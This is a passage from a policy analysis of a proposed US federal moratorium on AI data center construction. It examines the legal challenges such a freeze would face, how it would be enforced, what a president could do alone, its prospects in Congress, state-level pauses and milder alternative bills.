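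If developers won, they would normally get money rather than permission to build. They would sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, where the case could take years, and the freeze would stay in force during that time. Congress could reduce the risk by exempting projects already under way, but this would weaken the freeze. It could instead set up a compensation fund, but this would be expensive and politically awkward for a bill aimed at rich companies.

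The first takings suits against local freezes offer little guidance on a federal one. In Hill County, Texas, a company with rights to buy 800 acres sought $100 million after the county imposed a one-year halt. According to The National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the company's best argument was that Texas counties have no authority to impose such a halt. That argument would not apply to Congress, which does not get its powers from a state legislature. The county later withdrew the moratorium, as The National Law Review reported in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause*, so no court ruled on compensation.

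### Due process and vague words

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process. This requirement is easy for economic legislation to meet, because a court asks only whether Congress could rationally have thought the law would serve a legitimate purpose, such as protecting electricity customers or slowing a potentially dangerous technology. Developers would not be entitled to individual hearings, because Congress would be making a general rule rather than judging one company's case.

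Several other claims that developers bring against towns would fail against Congress. The Constitution's ban on impairing contracts and the "dormant" commerce clause, which stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade, do not apply to Congress. A claim of unequal treatment could proceed, but the government would again need only a rational reason for treating AI data centers differently from steel mills.

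Whether a freeze would violate free speech rights is less settled. Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers* mentions possible First Amendment claims against state rules. A developer might compare data centers to printing presses and cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The bill's use test does single out AI models, but the freeze would not depend on what any model wrote, and existing models could keep running. A court would probably treat the freeze as a rule about buildings, though no court has ruled on such a claim.

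Due process also requires a law to be clear enough that people can tell what it forbids. The bill does not define "at scale" or "upgrading", but a vagueness challenge to the whole freeze would probably fail. Courts tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation than in criminal law, and the bill covers a new gigawatt campus for training AI on any reading. The university with a 2 MW cluster would have a better case, but only against the freeze as applied to it.

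Judges would be more likely to interpret the unclear words narrowly. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), a wetlands case, the Supreme Court said that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to significantly shift power over private land from the states to Washington. A moratorium on new AI data centers would clearly cover construction, but it might not clearly cover an owner replacing chips in an existing one. The law would then be valid but limit compute much less than its sponsors intended.

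Congress could avoid the problem with better definitions. A Senate permitting bill released in September covers demand of 20 MW or more, measures phased projects by their expected final size, and excludes computers that only support a factory or other business. The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) notes that even this bill uses more than one definition of a data center, so lawyers would still have to check each project. Alternatively, Congress could let an agency define an upgrade and revise the definition as hardware changed.

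### A later Congress could ignore the conditions

Congress could end the freeze without meeting the bill's many conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next. If Congress passed a one-sentence law in 2029 saying that the moratorium no longer applied, the freeze would end even if no law on jobs, unions or AI safety existed. A court would apply the newer law because it prevails when two statutes conflict.

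Something similar happened to the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. In 1978, the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished dam, on which the government had spent more than $100 million, because it threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Under the Endangered Species Act, the judges could not weigh the money against the fish's survival. The following year, Congress exempted the dam in a spending bill, and it opened.

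The industry could ask for the same kind of rider, or for a partial exemption, for example for military work or for sites already under construction. The freeze's main protection would be the difficulty of passing any federal law. Repeal would need majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A Congress that found the full list impossible could end the freeze on easier terms, but a minority in the Senate could keep the freeze in place long after most members wanted to end it.

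The conditions could still matter politically. A senator who voted to resume construction without rules on AI safety would have to explain why, and campaigners could cite the conditions.

### A ban without a penalty

The moratorium bill names no penalty for companies that disobey it, so it matters a great deal who could enforce it. Other data center bills set penalties. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio says his bill on electricity costs would allow fines of up to "$15 million a day" (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). A bill on environmental reporting would let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) penalize an operator whose report was six months late (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*).

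The attorney general could probably ask a federal judge to order a builder to stop, even if the law imposing the freeze did not expressly provide for such an order. The Supreme Court held in 1960 that the government could get a court order against steel companies that were obstructing a river with waste, although the statute did not expressly provide for one. The first company to break the freeze might lose only the time and money it had spent on construction. If it then defied the judge's order, it would be in contempt of court, and the judge could impose daily fines or jail the managers responsible.

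Neighbors and environmental groups would have a harder time enforcing the moratorium in court. The lawsuit that stopped the Tellico Dam relied on a clause in the Endangered Species Act that allows citizens to sue, and the moratorium bill has no such clause. Since 2001, the Supreme Court has been very reluctant to let private parties enforce a federal statute unless Congress clearly gave them that right. A group could perhaps sue the Energy Department for failing to publish one of the quarterly reports the bill requires. It probably could not make the Justice Department sue a builder, since courts rarely review a decision not to enforce.

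The Energy Secretary could gather evidence by demanding documents and inspecting sites. The Secretary could also make future permits depend on compliance, but this would have less effect because few data centers need a permit from the Energy Department. A president who disliked the freeze could therefore leave it largely unenforced.

Many companies would obey anyway, because lenders and insurers would not want to back illegal construction and contractors might be unable to collect their fees in court. The bill's export ban would have more force than its construction ban, because Commerce would presumably enforce the export ban through existing export law, which punishes willful violations with up to 20 years in prison.

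Congress could fix the bill's enforcement gap in a few lines by setting a daily fine and allowing states or residents to sue. Nobody appears to have published a legal analysis of how the bill would work without these provisions.

### What a president could do alone

The president has no general power to halt private construction. In 1952, the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. To freeze data center construction without a new law, a president would need an existing law that covered some part of the work. President Trump wants data centers built faster, so this option mainly matters for a later president.

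No one clearly has the legal power to impose a national freeze. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) finds no federal permit that every data center project requires. State and local authorities generally decide where data centers go, and more than 4,200 operate in the United States. Federal approvals apply to particular features, such as a new nuclear reactor, an interstate gas pipeline or construction that fills in a protected wetland. A president who blocked all of these approvals would stop some projects but not others.

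#### Federal land

A president has the most control over federal land. The Energy Department selected four of its sites for AI data centers in July 2025, and TechRadar's *Public lands belong in public hands* reports that the companies Carlyle and CyrusOne are developing projects on Army property in Texas and Utah. A new administration could stop offering leases, but canceling signed ones might mean paying damages. Most data centers are on private land, so a freeze on federal land would have little effect on compute.

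The 2010 ban on deepwater drilling shows that agencies must justify a freeze even on government property. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to exploratory drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, affecting 33 rigs. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the order less than four weeks later. He found that the department had not adequately explained why a disaster on one rig justified stopping the others. Salazar issued a new order with a fuller explanation in July and lifted it in October.

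An agency that stopped data centers on federal land would also have to justify its decision, with reasons that fit the statute it acted under. A land agency could cite water or wildlife with much less legal risk than the danger of superintelligence. Courts do not require Congress to justify a statute with an administrative record.

#### Air permits and environmental review

Many data centers need air permits for generators, but state and local agencies issue most of these permits. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, for which the state listed 184 existing construction permits for air pollution and 21 active applications, according to the research service. The great majority of the permits were for diesel backup generators. The EPA could tighten national standards, but that takes years of rule-making, and companies could comply by switching to cleaner equipment. The Clean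 Air Act also requires regulators to decide on a complete application for a major new source within a year, so they could not legally delay those decisions indefinitely.

Federal environmental review has a similar weakness. The National Environmental Policy Act makes agencies study the effects of their own decisions, such as leasing land or approving a pipeline. It does not cover private data centers that need no federal approval or money. When the law applies, it requires a study but not a particular result, and in 2023 Congress generally limited the longest kind of study to two years.

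President Biden's pause on gas exports is a closer precedent for a moratorium. In January 2024, his administration stopped deciding new applications to export liquefied natural gas to countries without a free trade agreement with the United States while it updated its studies of prices and climate effects. It could do this because exporters need the Energy Department's approval. Exports that had already been approved were not affected. In July, a federal judge in Louisiana suspended the pause, finding that it probably violated the department's duty to act on applications. Trump ended what remained of it in January 2025. A president could not pause new data centers in the same way, because their developers do not have to apply for a comparable federal approval.

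#### Connections to the grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission, which gives it some influence over the largest sites. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked it to consider setting rules for connecting new users above 20 MW to the transmission system. The request was meant to speed up connections, but FERC could also use authority over connections to impose tougher terms, such as requiring a data center to supply its own power or shut down during a power shortage.

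A complete refusal would be much harder to defend. FERC must prevent unreasonable discrimination between grid users, so it would have to explain why a data center could not connect when a factory with the same demand could. States might claim the authority for themselves, and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School expects such disputes over new data center legislation to reach the courts (Davidson, 2026, *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple*). A company could also avoid the interstate grid by building a gas plant beside its servers, as many already do.

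#### Emergency economic powers

Declaring a national emergency activates powers that Congress has written into other statutes, but it does not let a president suspend ordinary law. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* describes how the 2025 declaration lets agencies waive or reorder their normal procedures, which helps people trying to build.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act goes further, but it requires an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and it covers only property in which foreigners have an interest. A president could perhaps use it to block a foreign investor's money, but not to stop an American company from building with American money. Imported chips are a more interesting target, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. Blocking those imports would limit compute without restricting construction,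 but the president would still have to identify a foreign threat, and it is hard to describe the danger from AI trained in the United States as foreign. No lawyer appears to have examined this idea in print.

Courts would also be suspicious if an agency imposed a national freeze under a generally worded law. In 2021, the Supreme Court ended a national eviction moratorium that health officials had imposed under an old disease-control law. The Court said Congress must speak clearly when it gives an agency power of such economic importance.

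#### The Defense Production Act

The strongest precedent for a president stopping construction dates from April 1942. To save steel, copper and labor for the war, the War Production Board banned new building without its permission above $500 for most housing and $5,000 for commercial buildings. Projects already under way could continue, but the board could review them one by one and halt those that wasted materials. The board had clear authority, because Congress had just given the president power to allocate scarce materials and had made violations a crime.

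The Defense Production Act of 1950 contains a similar allocation power. In October 1950, during the Korean War, officials used it to ban the construction of buildings for amusement, such as bowling alleys and dance halls. A president could argue that data centers are consuming transformers, turbines and chips that the armed forces need, and direct those goods elsewhere.

The argument would depend on a real shortage, because the act allows control of the civilian market only for scarce materials essential to national defense, and only when defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The Mercatus Center quotes a broad definition of national defense that includes energy production and homeland security, but stopping AI because it might become dangerous is different from reserving a scarce material, such as copper for ships. The Institute for Law & AI warns that powers "designed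 for steel mills and tank factories" fit AI disputes awkwardly, though it is discussing demands on AI companies rather than limits on their buildings.

Presidents have recently used the Defense Production Act to expand supply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* compares Trump's use of it for energy infrastructure with Biden's in 2022. Congress has to renew the act periodically. The Institute for Law & AI describes an extension that ran only through September 2026, so later use would depend on another renewal. Even if Congress renews the act, a president could probably use it to divert scarce equipment from some data centers for a while, but a lasting national freeze would need a new law.

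## Can it pass, and what could it achieve without passing?

The moratorium bill is nowhere near having the votes to pass Congress. At the end of August, Congress's record for the House version listed Ocasio-Cortez and 14 cosponsors, all Democrats, and no action since the day she introduced it. Sanders sponsors the Senate version, and it is unclear whether any other senator has cosponsored it.

### Counting the votes

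Both bills lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have to reintroduce them, and every cosponsor would have to sign on again. The two sponsors could at least use the reintroduction to fix the text, for example by adding a penalty or defining what counts as an upgrade.

The new Congress will be friendlier to a moratorium. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The table assumes every member votes.

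| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

The last column far overstates the bill's prospects, because most Democrats do not support a freeze. Besides the 15 sponsors, Pallone, Pingree, Frost, Jayapal and the two members-elect who spoke at the Capitol in November have backed a national halt. If all the sponsors return in January, there will be 21 known supporters, or 8 percent of the new House majority. There may be others, but the bill would need roughly ten times that number to pass.

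Trump would probably veto it anyway, so the bill has little chance before a new president takes office in January 2029. Democrats could try attaching a freeze to a spending bill that Trump needed, but they would risk a government shutdown over a policy that divides them. Budget reconciliation avoids the Senate's 60-vote threshold, but Senate rules restrict it to provisions that mainly concern taxes and spending. That would allow a tax on data centers but almost certainly not a ban on building them.

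Getting a hearing will be much easier. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, still firmly opposed data center bans in mid-November, according to Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* (2026). Pallone is in line to replace him. McGovern, an original cosponsor of the bill, is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, according to Times Republican. That committee normally decides which bills reach the House floor and on what terms.

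The party's leaders have been much more cautious. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, said in the summer that a moratorium was "not a position that I've articulated at this moment", Siegel and Portuondo reported. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, told union leaders in July that his caucus wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'"

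Neither leader is known to have taken a position on the freeze since the election. Jeffries has supported tighter limits on chip exports. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as leader on December 1, has promised to investigate Nvidia.

The election results could push them either way. In an NBC exit poll cited by MeriTalk, 56 percent of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But in an October poll of likely voters in New York's race for governor, only 2 percent named AI data centers as their most important issue.

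### Pallone's threat

Pallone endorsed a national moratorium in June, but by late July he was using it mainly as a threat. Siegel (2026) reports in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* that Pallone would first pursue pollution rules, standards for choosing sites and protections for electricity customers. If Congress could not put these measures in place, Pallone said, "the possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly real".

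The threat works only if companies believe that refusing the guardrails makes a freeze more likely. Suppose a company expects the guardrails to cost it $500 million and a freeze to cost it $10 billion. It should accept the guardrails if refusing would raise the chance of a freeze by more than 5 percentage points. As long as Trump can veto a freeze, most companies would probably estimate a smaller increase. The threat is stronger for a company whose site would still be half built in 2029, when another president might sign a bill with no exemption for work under way.

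Companies also have to believe that accepting the guardrails would spare them a moratorium. Pallone's demands are specific enough to make that believable. Sanders's are much harder to satisfy, because the moratorium bill's conditions include sharing the industry's wealth and preventing job losses. Campaigners who want to slow AI would also still have reason to seek a freeze after electricity bills stopped rising. A company might reasonably conclude that it would pay for the guardrails and still face the campaign for a moratorium.

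It also matters whether Pallone would go through with it. His softer tone in July made it clearer what companies could do to avoid a freeze, but also showed that he would rather not impose one. Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior Democrat on his committee, said she did not support the moratorium: "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'"

As chairman, Pallone could make smaller, more credible threats. He could refuse to advance bills the industry wants, such as those to speed up permits or override state AI rules. He could also summon executives to testify and demand documents about their companies' power contracts. None of this requires 60 senators or the president's signature. But it would only get companies to stop resisting the guardrails. Congress would still have to pass them, and Trump would have to sign them.

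So far the threat of a moratorium has led to talks with technology companies. Over four months, Pallone's staff met with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI to ask about energy, environmental effects and their dealings with local communities, though some of those meetings probably took place before he endorsed a moratorium.

Other concessions are harder to credit to Pallone. Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) reports that the White House pledge on power costs has grown from seven signers to 327. But the pledge began in March, before his endorsement, and the companies faced anger from voters as well as members of Congress.

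### States that have tried it

Governors can make a more believable threat because many can pause permits on their own authority. At least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium in October, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

#### Maine

Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project already under way. The federal bill has no exception for such projects either. Exempting that one project might have saved Maine's pause without weakening it much, but a national exemption would weaken the federal bill far more because it would let companies finish many of the largest sites in the country.

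#### New York

In May, New York Governor Kathy Hochul said she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium". The legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium in June. On July 14, she imposed her own one-year pause by executive order (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The bill goes further than her order, and it is unclear whether she has signed or vetoed it.

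New York offers the best evidence that a strict proposal can make a milder one acceptable. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, said it supported Governor Hochul's pause over the legislature's stricter bill. Its president called her position "pretty moderate", although in May Hochul had ruled out any pause. But she faced other pressures besides the bill. She said the size of the 30 projects awaiting approval had helped change her mind, and an August poll found that voters backed her pause by two to one.

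A national freeze would be harder for these companies to accept. During New York's pause they can build in Ohio or Virginia, but a federal law would apply in every state.

#### Texas

Texas is the most surprising case, because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had welcomed the industry. In August he stopped approvals for new data centers to connect to the state's grid while officials audited the projects waiting to join. On September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to pause data center permits too. The agency's automated system kept approving some construction permits until campaigners noticed, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune article reprinted by La Nación. The agency then shut down electronic filing and required paper forms.

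Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers passed stricter rules. Two weeks later, the agency resumed reviewing permits because the grid operator had finished collecting information on the projects' effects on communities. The operator had answers from 93 percent of 465 projects but had not published its findings, which it planned to give regulators on December 10. It is unclear whether the pause on grid connections has ended.

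At least one large project seems to have benefited. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* cites a Politico report that SpaceX had received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data center at Starbase. Hinojosa takes office in January and can try to restore the pause, but a permit already granted is harder to undo. According to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*, the investment bank TD Cowen expects the resumption to lead Democrats to press her for a firm stand, which would make an early agreement with developers less likely.

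#### How far the state cases carry over

Support for a pause can grow quickly, including among Republicans. In New Mexico, colleagues told Representative Micaela Lara Cadena in July that her proposed moratorium was "dead on arrival". KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that by December the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had promised a pause on her first day in office. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch* (2026) reports that Governor Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, endorsed a multiyear moratorium, while a senator from her party drafted one that would expire at the end of 2027.

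The federal bill goes much further than these states have. State officials mostly talk about electricity, water and nearby residents, and most of the pauses would end on a set date or once the state had written rules for data centers. None depends on Congress regulating AI. The states are therefore decent evidence that a short national pause on large sites could become popular, but weak evidence that an open-ended freeze meant to slow AI development could.

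New supporters can also weaken the rules that follow a pause. Lara Cadena complained that politicians who had helped bring Project Jupiter, a huge campus for Oracle and OpenAI, to New Mexico were "co-opting those efforts to dilute them". Nathan Small, a lawmaker who backed the project, says he now wants strong state rules after hearing from his constituents. Pallone could face the same problem in Congress if Democrats endorsed his threat mainly to settle for a modest bill.

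### What might pass instead

The Ratepayer Protection Act has come closest to becoming law. It would require state utility regulators to consider, within two years, making data centers of 100 MW or more pay the full added cost of the grid equipment that serves them, but regulators could reject the idea. The House passed the bill 417 to 3 on September 16. Two weeks later, a Senate vote to advance it failed 57 to 43, three short of the 60 votes needed.

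Only four Democratic senators voted yes, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Schumer objected that the bill was optional, saying, "We want it mandatory." KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs* reports that Democrats instead proposed the GRID Savings Act, which would require large data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they need.

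Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would go further by letting federal regulators approve the retail rates that many utilities charge data centers above 50 MW. It would not cover cooperatives or publicly owned utilities (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Greg Landsman Wants Federal Rules on Data Center Power Costs*, 2026). Saxena reports that Landsman plans to combine it with rules on water, land and secrecy agreements in one large bill next year.

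Bans on building data centers on federal land are also gaining support. Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced one on November 11, and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan plans to revive hers from July. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who will lead the Senate's energy committee, is working on another, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Trump wants data centers on that land, so he would probably veto a standalone bill. Democrats might have more success adding a clause to the Interior Department's annual funding bill, since Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that writes it.

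Two bills would require operators of AI data centers above 50 MW to file annual environmental reports with the EPA. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential business information, and lead a one-year study of the industry's effects, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, proposed three more bills the day after the election. The first would deny federal grid money to states that did not make large data centers pay their full electricity costs. The second would give data centers that took no public subsidies faster federal permits and access to federal land. The third would set standards for water use and require large industrial sites to disclose how much water they use.

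| Measure | Less local and environmental harm | Time to legislate | Slower AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Lower bills, if states adopt the standard | No | No |
| Mandatory cost rules | Lower bills | No | Hardly |
| Ban on federal land | Yes, on and near that land | Only for projects there | Hardly |
| Environmental reporting | Indirectly | No, but better information for lawmakers | No |
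| Chamber of Progress proposals | Lower bills and less water use | No | No, and possibly faster |

Mandatory cost rules probably have the best chance, because the House has almost unanimously backed the principle and the Data Center Coalition says its members already intend to pay their full costs. The coalition mainly objects to rules that single out data centers, so it might accept one that covered every large user of power. Democrats would still need votes from at least four Republican senators and Trump's signature.

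Such rules would do almost nothing to slow AI. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, so a $1 billion charge for new power lines would add about 2 percent. Companies already pay far more than that to get chips and electricity sooner.

The proposal for faster permits would work against a freeze. If Democrats accepted it in exchange for ending subsidies, the campaign to stop data centers would have helped some companies build them sooner.
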